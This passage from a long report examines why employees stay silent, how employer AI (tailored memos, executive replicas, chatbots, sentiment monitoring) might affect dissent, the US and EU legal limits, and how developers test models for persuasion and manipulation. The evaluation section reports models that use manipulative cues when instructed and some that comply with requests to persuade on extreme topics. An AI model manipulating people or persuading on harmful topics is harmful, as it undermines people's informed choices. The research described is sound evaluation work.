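Only nine people mentioned punishment. More worried about what colleagues and bosses would think of them. An employee with a reputation as a troublemaker may lose the trust and cooperation they need to do the job, and then miss out on promotion. One woman at a consulting firm was less concerned about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family".

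Of the 34 people who had stayed silent, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Often, those colleagues had told them so in private. In Kuran's model of preference falsification, by contrast, people keep quiet partly because they underestimate how many others agree with them. Publishing an accurate staff survey could correct that underestimate, but it might do little for these interviewees, because many of them already knew that colleagues shared their concern.

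The figure of 34 out of 40 probably overstates how common silence is. Milliken and colleagues recruited students from four part-time MBA classes for a study of when people raise problems with their superiors, and that topic would appeal to people with a story to tell. The researchers also asked about any occasion in the students' current jobs, which some had held for many years. The interviews are better evidence about people's reasons, because the researchers promised confidentiality and interviewees had little to gain from pretending to have kept quiet.

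Even so, people can report only the reasons they are aware of. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and later surveys to study what employees take for granted about speaking up. An employee may assume, for example, that nobody should raise a problem without a solution, or that a boss who designed a process will take criticism of it personally. Such beliefs can stop people from making even suggestions that would help the firm. Detert and Edmondson thought that people learn them early, from parents, teachers and sports coaches. If so, an employer's messages would have to overcome beliefs that employees held before they took the job.

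### Silence as a property of teams

Colleagues may also learn these beliefs from each other. To test this, Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations in Portugal for *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. Employees rated how open their team's manager was to hearing about problems, how free people in the organisation felt to express their views, and how far they themselves shared the assumptions that Detert and Edmondson had described. They also rated how well various statements explained any times they had stayed silent in the previous six weeks. Some statements were about fear, and others were about resignation, such as "because nothing will change, anyway".

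Team membership accounted for about 23% of the variation in employees' assumptions about speaking up. Teammates' assumptions were noticeably similar, though most of the variation was between individuals.

This figure also shows how much precision a firm loses when it assigns whole teams to different messages. Suppose Brackwater had 50 teams of 20 and wanted to test whether a new kind of memo changes these assumptions. With a correlation of 0.23 within teams, the variance of the result would be about 5.4 times as large as with unrelated people (1 + 19 × 0.23). The 1,000 employees would give about as much information as 186 unrelated people.

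Teams with more open managers reported less silence, especially resigned silence (a coefficient of −0.75) but also fearful silence (−0.49). Knoll and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between the climate of the whole organisation and resigned silence (−0.19), and detected none with fearful silence. A chief executive's announcement that "all views are welcome" may therefore matter less than how team leaders react to complaints.

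These are correlations from a single questionnaire, so other explanations are possible. Someone who has given up on being heard may rate any manager as closed. Knoll and colleagues also acknowledge that people with similar assumptions may join the same team, that managers may choose such people, and that people who think differently may leave. The researchers reached employees through their managers and collected many of the questionnaires in person, so the most frightened employees may have declined to take part or given safer answers.

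Resignation may be the more common problem. SIOP, a professional society for psychologists who study work, cites evidence that apathy keeps more people quiet than fear does. The two problems need different remedies. An anonymous form can help someone who is afraid of the boss, but someone who thinks nothing will change has no more reason to fill in the form than to speak at a meeting.

### Messages that deter without persuading

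Employees at Tech were often aware of the manipulation and still felt its effects. A message may likewise keep people quiet even if nobody believes it. Suppose Brackwater holds a lavish event to celebrate its merger. The chief executive's speech convinces no one, but 1,000 people attend and see each other applaud. An engineer who had planned to object may conclude that management is determined, has money to spend and can get everyone to play along. She may then stay quiet because she expects to lose, even though she still thinks the merger is a mistake.

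In 2015, Haifeng Huang made this kind of argument about a state, describing propaganda as a signal of the government's power. Unlike the silent doubters in Kuran's model, people who receive such a signal may know that others share their doubts, but they stay silent because they expect the people in charge to win. The argument applies only partly to employers. A firm can withhold a promotion or dismiss someone, but it cannot imprison them, and an employee with another job offer has little to fear.

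Some of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees drew similar conclusions about power. A research engineer said that "employees who are rewarded are the ones who go along with the plan". But he seems to have learned this by seeing who was rewarded, and the study did not test whether any official message had the same effect.

Outside observers cannot easily tell whether employees have been persuaded or deterred, for example by a campaign before a union vote. Suppose Brackwater warns that it might close its Leeds depot if staff there vote for a union, and most of them vote against. They may have decided that a union would be bad for them even if the depot stayed open, or they may still want one and fear for the depot. A secret ballot protects voters from individual punishment, but the depot could still close if the union won. Researchers would have to ask employees what they think of unions and,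 separately, what they expect management to do.

With political campaigns, selection is a bigger problem. Employees may give money to the same candidates as their chief executive because they live in the same district, depend on the same industry, or chose an employer whose politics they like. A change in their donations after a new chief executive with different politics arrived would be stronger evidence of influence. Even then, if colleagues could see who gave what, some employees might donate only to stay on good terms with the boss.

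### What AI would change

What follows is inference from the field studies and the earlier experiments.

The most obvious change is the lower cost. ConsultancyCo spent £250,000 a year to keep 150 people feeling that they belonged, while software can write 1,000 friendly memos very cheaply. But an expensive event shows that a firm has money and is willing to spend it on its plans, whereas any firm could send the memos. If employees know this, even a large number of enthusiastic AI-written memos should deter fewer of them from speaking up than the celebration would. A tailored memo could deter people for a different reason, because an employee whose memo refers to her comments in last year's survey learns that the firm keeps track of what she says, even if the writer meant to be helpful.

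Employers might also use AI to imitate the personal contact that a firm loses as it grows. An AI replica of an executive can talk to every employee every day, which the owner of a firm of 150 people could not. It seems unlikely to produce the same loyalty, because employees value being on first-name terms with the owner partly because the owner knows who they are and may remember them when a better job comes up.

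A staff chatbot's speed could matter when rumours spread. If employees ask it whether people who criticise a merger lose promotions, it can answer before the rumour reaches another department. Managers who read the questions would also learn of the rumour sooner. But the chatbot could not properly explain why a particular person missed a promotion, and employees would expect it to say that the firm welcomes criticism whether or not that was true.

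Tailoring messages might help an employer deal with the loyalties that Willmott regarded as an obstacle. Software could present the merger to engineers as a matter of professional standards and to union members as a way to protect jobs. But the gains from tailoring have usually been small, and different versions could weaken the culture they were meant to support. If warehouse staff and engineers are given different accounts of what the firm values, the engineer at the hospital can no longer count on the warehouse staff to expect her call.

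AI would probably make different managers' messages more alike. Using the same assistant, a team leader who hates criticism and one who welcomes it could both send an email thanking staff for their honest feedback. Employees would then find it harder to judge managers by their messages. This would hurt newcomers most, because they have not yet seen how their manager behaves. Some might raise a concern with a manager who hates criticism, and others might learn to ignore such emails.

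The same assistants could change the messages that employees send to management. Milliken and colleagues cite several studies in which subordinates played down bad news when they reported to superiors. An employee who asks an assistant to make a complaint sound more professional may get a version that plays it down further. But a junior engineer who lacks confidence could use the assistant to set out a concern clearly and find evidence for it, which might help people who believe they must never raise a problem without proof or a solution. Researchers could ask managers to rate how serious the problems seem in complaints written with and without an assistant, without telling them which is which.

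### What AI would leave alone

Better messages do not change who decides pay, promotions and redundancies. A chatbot would also do little for the interviewees who kept quiet to protect a colleague or a friendship. If an engineer reports anonymously that a teammate has skipped safety checks, the teammate may still guess who did it, and the two will still have to work together.

AI could read every comment from 1,000 employees, which would remove one practical excuse for ignoring them, but it would not make management act on them. If Brackwater invites comments through a chatbot, thanks each person by name and then changes nothing, employees may become more resigned than if it had never asked.

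Employees also learn from what happens to each other. One interviewee, at a not-for-profit organisation, had seen colleagues get bad assignments after falling out of favour. If Brackwater's chatbot praises an engineer for questioning the merger and her manager then gives her the worst territory in the country, her colleagues will pay more attention to the assignment than to the praise.

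## Systems in use: how common they are, reported cases and legal limits

The employers in those field studies relied on events, managers and newsletters. Evidence on employers' use of AI comes mostly from surveys, many by companies that sell communication software, and from executives describing their own projects. These sources are better for learning what firms are trying than how it affects employees.

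### How many communicators and managers use AI

In a survey by Workshop, which sells software for internal emails, 42% of communicators said they use AI daily. According to the University of Minnesota, the hundreds of respondents mainly use it to produce content, plan, and summarise employees' feedback. AI therefore already handles messages both to and from employees at many firms. But communicators who answer a software company's survey may be keener on new tools than other communicators, and "daily use" could mean anything from improving a headline to generating a whole announcement.

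In the same survey, 95% of teams used email, and 81% called it their most effective channel. Most employees who receive AI-written messages from their employer probably get them as ordinary emails, not from a talking avatar.

Managers also write many of the messages that employees read, but figures on how many use AI for this are harder to find. The *IC Index 2026* (2026) is a survey of 5,000 UK workers in organisations with at least 500 employees. The Institute of Internal Communication, a professional association, produced it with Ipsos Karian and Box, a consultancy that sells employee research. More than half of the managers surveyed said they typically spend 30 minutes or less a day communicating with their teams, so they might want software that drafts an email in seconds.

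Many managers already tailor messages without AI. In the same survey, 65% of employees agreed that their manager was good at adapting communication to the team's context. Of those, 70% found their employer's messages relevant, compared with 29% of the other employees. Some of that gap may be because people who like their manager rate everything higher.

There is less evidence of automated tailoring at work. In 2023, the software company Firstup told SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, that it used its own product to choose when, where and how each of its employees received messages. It reported a 151% rise in views, likes and similar activity over a year. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the rise the software caused. Firstup was also describing how it delivered messages, which can vary even when every employee receives the same argument.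 It is not known how many employers vary the argument itself.

Employees do not seem to want more messages, according to a 2026 survey by Korbyt, which sells workplace communication software, and the research arm of the publication Reworked. Kimmel's *The AI Golden Rule for Internal Comms* reports the finding.

Many employees also don't know what their employer is doing with AI. In the institute's survey, 67% of senior leaders agreed that leaders had clearly explained how their organisation would use AI, but 27% of non-managers agreed. Leaders who think they have already explained a staff chatbot may see little reason to explain it again.

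### How many employees read the original message

Only 12% of employees read internal messages in full and 28% first encounter company news through AI, according to IT Brief UK's report on a survey by Fresh, a software company owned by the IT firm Advania UK. Inside Telecom's *AI Is Rewriting Your CEO's Messages and Most Companies Don't Know It*, which carries Fresh's announcement from May 2026, presents AI summaries as the most common way of discovering company news, ahead of the intranet, leaders' emails and word of mouth.

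Fresh surveyed 1,000 professionals in the UK and the US, including people who write internal messages and people who receive them. The trade press coverage does not make clear how Fresh recruited them or how many were ordinary employees. If half were message writers, the figures for employees would come from about 500 people. That would be enough for a rough estimate if Fresh had chosen them at random, but if it had recruited mainly people who use a lot of software, a larger sample would not correct the bias. Fresh also has a commercial interest in the results, because an employer who thinks nobody reads its messages is more likely to buy a product that promises to fix this.

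Most respondents (72%) still first encounter company news in some way other than through AI. The categories also overlap, since an employee who opens the chief executive's email and reads the AI summary at the top could reasonably answer either "AI" or "leadership emails".

The Institute of Internal Communication asked employees how people typically hear of big changes such as mergers and redundancies, and let them give several answers.

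| How employees hear about big changes | Mostly work at a computer | Seldom at a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manager | 35% | 36% |
| Internal channels, such as email and the intranet | 35% | 33% |
| Senior leadership team | 39% | 18% |
| Chief executive or most senior leader | 38% | 17% |
| Departmental leader | 31% | 18% |
| Word of mouth | 13% | 20% |

These answers are consistent with Fresh's, because someone who reads an AI summary of an email might count it as an internal channel. But they suggest that AI summaries are read mainly by people with desk jobs. At Brackwater, a payroll clerk might read about the merger in a summary, and a warehouse worker might hear about it from a colleague who has read one.

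The figure of 12% is at least plausible, because people have little time to read. Most employees in the institute's survey had ten minutes or less a day for their employer's communications, and one in five had hardly any time or none. At an ordinary reading speed, ten minutes is enough for about 2,400 words, and a few newsletters would easily exceed that. If 12% of employees read a memo and it moved them by 6 points, the average across Brackwater would rise by only 0.7 points. People who skim the memo or read a summary may also be persuaded, but possibly by a different message from the one the chief executive wrote.

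According to Enterprise Times, 98.6% of communicators in Fresh's survey knew that employees were filtering their messages with AI, but only 33% of organisations had formal policies or monitoring for this. Fresh's David Bowman advises employers to design messages that keep their meaning when summarised. An employer could test a message before sending it. For example, Brackwater could run its merger memo through the summarising software 100 times and count how many summaries mention the 40 job cuts. If 30 left the cuts out, the communications team could move the sentence about them to the top.

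Like tailored memos, summaries could weaken common knowledge even when they are accurate, because one engineer's summary may lead with the merger date and another's with the job cuts.

### What executive replicas are for

Reported replicas have quite different purposes. David Sandström, marketing chief at the payments company Klarna, expected his staff to be angry about a cut to his department's budget. He set up a phone line on which they could complain to an AI with a voice like his, according to Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?* He designed it to apologise quickly and take responsibility. "I just didn't want to hear the whining in the meetings anymore", he said at a webinar hosted by ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices. He wanted his meetings with staff to focus on the future once they had complained to the machine.

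Entrepreneur does not report how many people called, whether anyone passed their complaints on, or whether the meetings changed. If the system worked as Sandström intended, his staff would resemble the Brackwater team whose members moved their objections from a meeting to a private form. An apology from the machine might make some callers feel better, but others might resent it more than silence, since the person apologising was not there and the budget was still smaller.

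Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on a podcast that employees rehearse their slide presentations with "Dara AI", a replica of him, before presenting to him. Entrepreneur reports that the replica's feedback resembles what he might say, such as where he would ask for more clarity. This probably saves time, but if employees drop ideas that get poor feedback from the replica, Khosrowshahi will hear fewer ideas that might have changed his mind. Uber would then lose some of the disagreement that keeps organisations learning in March's simulation.

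The Irish Times reported that Meta wanted an animated Mark Zuckerberg character to talk with employees and give them feedback, so that they might feel more connected to him. Entrepreneur puts the potential audience at 79,000 people. Zuckerberg was helping to train and test the character in April 2026, but realistic characters were difficult to offer widely because they need a lot of computing power to respond without a delay. Meta does not seem to have launched the character publicly since, so it is unknown whether it would make employees feel closer to him.

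Of the three, only Uber's replica comes with a report that employees actually use it, and that report comes from the man it imitates.

### A planned experiment on AI as a listener

Tamme and Levin (2026), in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, propose a field experiment at a consulting firm with about 30,000 employees to test whether AI listens to employees as well as people do. A management conference in Berlin accepted the paper for presentation in October 2026, but it is a research plan and has no results yet.

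The researchers plan to randomly assign about 2,000 consultants to three groups. One group will have no organised way to raise ideas and concerns, another will have surveys and a human coach, and the third will have a weekly conversation with an AI agent. They will then follow the consultants' performance ratings for three to six months.

Tamme and Levin think that listening to employees helps a firm in two ways. Managers learn about problems they could not see for themselves, and employees feel that someone values their opinion. AI might help managers learn more, because it can collect and sort far more comments than they can, but employees might feel less valued if they find it impersonal or suspect surveillance. To measure the two effects separately, the researchers will count the consultants' suggestions that the firm carries out and assess well-being with a questionnaire.

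The firm already runs about 250 team surveys in a normal week, but in a sample month only about 19% of them, or fewer than 50 a week, contained any written comment. The AI might draw out more comments just by asking follow-up questions.

If it does, the experiment will not show whether AI is a better listener than a person, because the AI group has conversations and the other group has surveys with coaching. A fourth group, with weekly conversations led by a human, would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of talking. Randomly assigning whole project teams to conditions would also make it harder for consultants in different conditions to discuss their experiences.

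The plan includes one measure that bears directly on dissent. The researchers will distinguish suggestions for improvement from warnings about harmful practices, which could show whether people tell an AI about problems they keep from a coach. They could also check whether the warnings lead to action. Tamme and Levin cite an analysis of 555 occasions when employees spoke up, in which firms acted on 83.1% of urgent issues, compared with an average of 71.1%. An AI that collected more warnings but made each sound less urgent might not help much.

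The proposed measures do not include whether consultants object openly in meetings, or what they think their colleagues believe. The AI could therefore appear to succeed while open disagreement declined. Performance ratings could also mislead, because if supervisors mark down people who complain, a channel that encourages complaints may appear to reduce performance.

### Monitoring what employees write to each other

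Employees know that management will see their survey answers in some form, but may not expect it to analyse their chats. In February 2024, CNBC reported that Walmart, Delta, Starbucks and other large American employers were customers of Aware, whose AI analyses workplace messages. Aware's sentiment tool could show how employees in a particular age group or region were reacting to a new company policy. The company's chief executive said this tool did not identify individuals, though a separate tool for investigations could. Delta confirmed it used Aware to follow trends and sentiment on its internal social platform, but the other customers did not necessarily use the sentiment tool.

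Such monitoring could help employees if it showed management that a plan was causing distress. It could also make employees more careful about what they write. If Brackwater's engineers learned that software was rating their messages and moved their complaints to a private group on their own phones, they would seem more cheerful in the official chat than they were.

An Amazon proposal came closer to direct suppression. In April 2022, The Intercept reported on internal documents describing a staff messaging app that would automatically block posts containing words such as "union" and "pay raise". The documents described a list of forbidden words, which does not require AI. Amazon replied that it had not approved the app and might never launch it.

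International Business Times UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) reports that, after a staff backlash and privacy concerns, Meta paused a programme that collected employees' data. The data were for training AI rather than monitoring opinions, but the case shows that employees at a firm heavily committed to AI could still object, and that management responded.

### Whether any employer has used AI to change beliefs or suppress dissent

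None of these cases shows that an employer used AI to change what its employees believed, or that AI stopped them from objecting. Sandström's phone line comes closest to an attempt to stop objections, because he openly wanted to move complaints out of meetings. But he offered people another place to complain, and there is no evidence that the line kept anyone from objecting in a meeting. An employer that monitors sentiment could use the information to target critics, but the reports about Aware's customers do not show that any of them did.

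The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that firms aren't using AI to win over likely critics. A firm that did so would have little reason to announce it, and each critic would see just one friendly memo. Outsiders would probably learn of it only through a leak, a lawsuit or an investigation. By contrast, executives talk openly about replicas at webinars because replicas make the company look modern.

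Employees also had reasons to keep quiet before any of these systems existed. In the Institute of Internal Communication's survey, 49% agreed that people at their workplace can share their opinions without fear of negative consequences, and 26% disagreed. Only 39% agreed among those who seldom work at a computer, and so have the least contact with workplace AI. The type of work probably explains most of that gap, but employees' silence is not in itself evidence that software caused it.

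### American law on employers' speech

Neither American labour law nor the EU's AI Act covers Brackwater's depot in Leeds, so suppose the firm also has a depot in Ohio and an office in Dublin.

American employers have wide freedom to argue with their staff. Under the National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private-sector employees, an employer may state its views on unions as long as it does not threaten reprisals or promise benefits. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the Supreme Court added that an employer who predicts harm from a union must base the prediction on objective facts about consequences outside its control. For example, a manager may say that a large customer has a written policy of avoiding unionised suppliers, if that is true, but may not threaten to close a depot in retaliation for unionising.

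A chatbot makes it harder for a firm to stay within this legal limit. If an engineer asks what will happen after a vote for the union, and the chatbot falsely says the workplace will close, the firm could be responsible for an unlawful threat that no manager wrote or approved. Tailored memos are also harder to investigate. If 1,000 employees each receive a different version, an investigator who obtains ten harmless ones will not know what the other 990 employees read.

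The law on compulsory meetings is less settled. In November 2024, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, ruled against Amazon for requiring warehouse workers to attend meetings before union votes in New York. The decision overturned a 1948 precedent. Employers could still hold meetings about unions if they announced the subject beforehand, made attendance voluntary, punished nobody for staying away and kept no record of who came. The rule's future is doubtful because Amazon challenged it in a federal appeals court and the board's membership has changed since President Trump returned to office in 2025.

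About a dozen states have passed bans of their own, which typically protect employees who refuse to attend meetings about politics, religion or unions. Some also cover other kinds of message. California's law, which took effect in January 2025, protected employees who declined to "receive" such communications, so it could have applied to a memo that they had to open and acknowledge. A federal judge blocked its enforcement in September 2025, finding that it probably conflicted with federal labour law and employers' freedom of speech. In Minnesota, an appeals court dismissed a challenge to a similar ban on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the ban was valid.

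All these rules restrict compulsion on particular subjects, so they would hardly affect a memo about merging two service departments, whether Brackwater tailored it or not. However, the federal Act also protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if they have no union. Brackwater therefore could not lawfully punish a group of Ohio engineers for signing a joint letter against the merger.

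The same protection limits surveillance. An employer may break the law by spying on union activity, or even by giving employees good reason to think it is. In 2022 the labour board's general counsel proposed presuming that intrusive electronic monitoring is unlawful if it would discourage a reasonable employee from such activity, but her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. The older rule still matters for tailored memos, because a memo can reveal what the sender knows. If an engineer has discussed a union only in private messages and then receives a memo that addresses her exact doubts, she might reasonably conclude that someone has been reading her messages.

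### European law on manipulation and emotion recognition

The EU AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

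Most tailored memos would not meet that test. If Brackwater truthfully tells an engineer in Dublin that the merger will shorten her journeys, it gives her a reason she can weigh. A more serious case would be a memo written by software to reassure her, when the software had been given data showing that her post was among the 40. If she turned down another job because of the memo and was then made redundant, she could point to a deception, a decision and a financial loss.

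The Act's harm requirement excludes much of what affects an organisation's beliefs. Suppose 1,000 slightly optimistic memos lead employees to overestimate their colleagues' support for the merger, so fewer object. The firm may make a worse decision, but it would be difficult to show that any employee had suffered significant harm. The Act mentions distorting the behaviour of groups, so a regulator could consider the memos together, but it would still have to find significant harm.

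A second ban covers AI that exploits people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Act gives extreme poverty as one example of such a situation, so an ordinary fear of redundancy might not count.

The Act also bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission interprets this ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. Software that detects anger in an engineer's voice on phone calls would be banned, but software that detects it in the words of her emails would not, even though an employer may well learn more from the words.

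The EU AI Act generally doesn't require an employer to tell staff that AI wrote a memo. The rule that people must be told they are dealing with AI applies to chatbots, and the rule on labelling AI-written text applies to text published to inform the public.

Data-protection law is likely to matter more for tailoring. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the very similar British law that covers the Leeds depot, an employer needs a lawful reason to use personal data and generally cannot reuse them for a purpose incompatible with the original one. If Brackwater collected comments to improve working conditions, it would struggle to justify using them to find the argument most likely to win over each critic. Employees can also ask for a copy of the data the firm holds about them, and so have a way to find out what their memos were based on. Data that reveal union membership have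 extra protection.

The table applies these rules to six things Brackwater might do. Several answers are uncertain because courts have not yet considered such cases.

| What Brackwater does | At the Ohio depot | At the Dublin office |
|---|---|---|
| Sends merger memos that stress true facts relevant to each reader's job | Lawful | Lawful under the AI Act, but data-protection law limits the data it can use |
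| Hints falsely that early supporters of the merger will keep their jobs | Possibly unlawful if it discourages employees from objecting together | Possibly banned as manipulation, if significant harm is likely |
| Uses private chats to write memos for union supporters | Probably unlawful if it amounts to surveillance of union activity, or appears to | Probably breaches data-protection law |
| Makes staff discuss a union vote with a chatbot | Possibly unlawful under the Amazon ruling, if that still applies | Not banned by the AI Act unless the chatbot manipulates them |
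| Has AI rate the mood of written comments | Generally lawful unless it targets union or other collective activity | Outside the ban on emotion recognition, but subject to data-protection law |
| Has AI infer anger from voices on calls | No general federal ban | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

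## Whether effects on groups need their own tests

Laws on manipulation and surveillance mostly apply after an employer has done something wrong. AI developers and public bodies also test how well models can change people's minds, often before release. Employees at a firm like Brackwater would read AI-written messages as members of a team, so it matters whether anyone tests how such messages affect teams.

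### What developers and public bodies measure

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a severe risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, until it revised its process for handling such risks in April 2025. Under the revision, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It now deals with persuasion through its rules on how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The framework therefore doesn't require tests of persuasion on individuals or groups, and the limits on political campaigning would not apply to internal documents such as a merger memo.

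The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a research category. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. Most other developers also leave it out of their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies, and only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation or persuasion among the threats they cover.

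Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" during interactions with people, and severe harm could reasonably follow. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested that model against this threshold. The company recruited 610 people online. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and could choose among manipulative techniques, and the others read flashcards that argued for or against the same position. The researchers compared how far people's views changed and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures,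 but not significantly more than its predecessor did, and it stayed below the level at which the company would have investigated further.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) extended this method to 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements. In the policy conversations, they counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false promises. These appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when they told it to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The extra cues often made no significant difference to what participants believed or did.

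Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "dyadic", meaning it takes place between two parties, and acknowledge that their tests only partly address the manipulation of groups. They also did not test AI as a tool for people who run influence campaigns, although that is closer to how a communications department would use it. King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents next. The company has continued to test for manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on these tests.

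The UK AI Security Institute has run the largest experiments. In a 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, institute researcher Anna Gausen lists five ways to evaluate AI's influence on people: checking whether a model refuses to manipulate, having it talk to simulated users, asking experts to provoke it into bad behaviour, studying records of real use, and running randomised trials on people. Gausen considers trials the best way to measure effects on people, and the institute's trials have had nearly 100,000 participants: 77,000 in the 2025 political experiments, 16,000 in games where an AI tried to get secret information out of them, and 3,500 who talked to AI companions over a month. These trials, including the month-long one, measured individuals rather than groups.

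Other researchers test only whether a model will try to persuade. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues had models argue with simulated users about 600 topics, ranging from cake to kidnapping, while another model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. They repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A similar test could show whether a model would agree to hint falsely at job losses. But researchers running it would have no reason to flag an honest memo in favour of a merger, whatever effect 1,000 copies of it had on a workforce.

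In the EU, providers of the most advanced models can follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that need particular attention, and companies that sign must work out how each could arise in practice. They must also define measurable levels of risk. The passage METR quotes requires companies to base these levels on a model's capabilities and allows them to add "other suitable metrics". Under that wording, a developer could measure effects on groups but would not have to.

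European Partnership for Democracy (2025) complained that the code's treatment of manipulation was too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation. Signatories have since discussed more specific scenarios, including widely distributed AI-generated content, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. An AI-written memo to a whole workforce is a small-scale example of such content, so a scenario like this could eventually lead to tests on groups.

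| Source of the test or rule | What it covers | Unit measured |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No persuasion test | None |
| Google DeepMind, cue counts | How often a model uses manipulative techniques | A message |
| Google DeepMind, human studies | Changes in belief and behaviour | A person, after a conversation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Deception, persuasion and attachment | A person, after a message, a conversation or a month of them |
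| Kowal and colleagues | Willingness to persuade a simulated user | A message |
| EU code of practice | Levels of risk based on a model's capabilities | Left to the developer |

None of these measures a group.

### What isolated people cannot show

The main argument for separate tests is that some outcomes cannot occur among people who never meet. A participant alone with a chatbot has no colleagues to misjudge and no meeting in which to object. Testing a million such people instead of 610 would make the estimates more precise but would not measure these outcomes.

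Even private opinions can differ between the two settings. Suppose an employee's support for a merger is Y(z, s), where z is 1 if she has read the memo and 0 if she hasn't, and s is the share of her colleagues who have read it. A one-to-one test measures Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), the memo's effect on someone whose colleagues have not seen it. An employer who writes to everyone changes both z and s, so the effect at work is

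Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)].

One-to-one tests leave out the effect of colleagues having read the memo too. Suppose two memos each raise a lone reader's support by 4 points. Colleagues repeat the arguments in the first memo, which adds 6 points, but find flaws in the second, which takes away 3. The first memo then raises support by 10 points and the second by 1, though both would score the same in a one-to-one test.

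Akbulut and colleagues' results also suggest that findings from one setting may not apply in another. Their model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US. Results could differ at least as much between paid strangers and colleagues who share a manager.

The argument for separate group tests is weaker for correlated error than for dissent. Researchers could ask isolated people to estimate how long 50 different projects will take after reading AI-written briefings. If everyone who read briefings from the same model were too optimistic about the same projects, the shared error would show up in their average, even without any discussion. Developers could add this to existing tests fairly easily. They would still need to test groups to find out whether discussion removes the error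 or strengthens it.

Second-order beliefs are a similar case. An isolated participant can guess how many other participants agree with a policy, and a message may change that guess. But the guess has no consequences, because she will never have to decide whether to speak up in front of those people.

### Why one-to-one tests might be enough

Developers can reasonably reply that a persuasion test is only meant to screen models. A private conversation with an attentive person gives a chatbot a good chance to persuade, so if it fails there, it will probably fail with busy employees too. Google DeepMind uses its human studies as an early warning that a model may be approaching its threshold. A developer that tests several versions of a model in a year needs a quick test that gives comparable results each time.

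This works well as a screen for persuasive skill but less well as a screen for effects on groups. It would have missed the effect of the soap opera in Mexico. It also does little to distinguish between models once nearly all of them can persuade. Knowing that two models can both persuade would be of little help to an employer choosing between them, or between a tailored memo and a staff meeting.

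Another objection is that effects on groups depend more on how an organisation uses a model than on the model itself. Brackwater could use the same software to write one memo for the noticeboard or 1,000 private ones, and the consequences for dissent might be quite different. No developer could test every arrangement its customers might choose. Gausen also says AI's influence depends on the context in which people use it, and OpenAI's reliance on usage rules is consistent with that view.

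This objection is largely right, but it is mostly about who should do the testing. If the risk comes from how an employer delivers messages, employers and their communication software vendors are best placed to test for it. They would not need to retest every new model, because a finding that private delivery discourages objections should hold for many models. Developers would still be responsible for whatever a model does in every firm, such as giving thousands of managers similar wording or complying with requests to identify likely critics. They can test for both without assembling groups.

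Groups might also correct the errors that an AI introduces. Google DeepMind uses a related idea in deciding how well to protect a manipulative model from theft. It recommends only moderate security, partly because society can defend itself against large-scale misuse and the harm would develop slowly.

Only a test on groups can establish whether colleagues correct each other. The group experiments suggest that correction requires someone with a reason to doubt the shared answer, and a workforce that relies on one chatbot may have few such people. Slow harm gives an organisation time to react only if somebody notices it, and people are less likely to notice harm that consists of colleagues keeping their doubts to themselves.

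Finally, trials on groups cost more. Kowal and colleagues already describe ordinary experiments on people as expensive and ethically difficult, which is one reason they use simulated users. When the outcome is private belief, a trial on teams needs roughly one and a half to three times as many people, according to the calculations below, so the extra cost is manageable. Team-level outcomes, such as whether anyone objected, are much more expensive to study because each team provides only one observation.

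These arguments support running a few large trials of common ways to use AI at work, rather than a group test for every model. Developers already have some of what they would need. Akbulut and colleagues ran their studies on Deliberate Lab, a platform for real-time social experiments, and have published their testing protocols. A first trial could use the platform to put paid strangers into temporary teams. But strangers have little to fear from each other, so a convincing test of dissent would eventually have to involve real colleagues.

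### One announcement delivered in four ways

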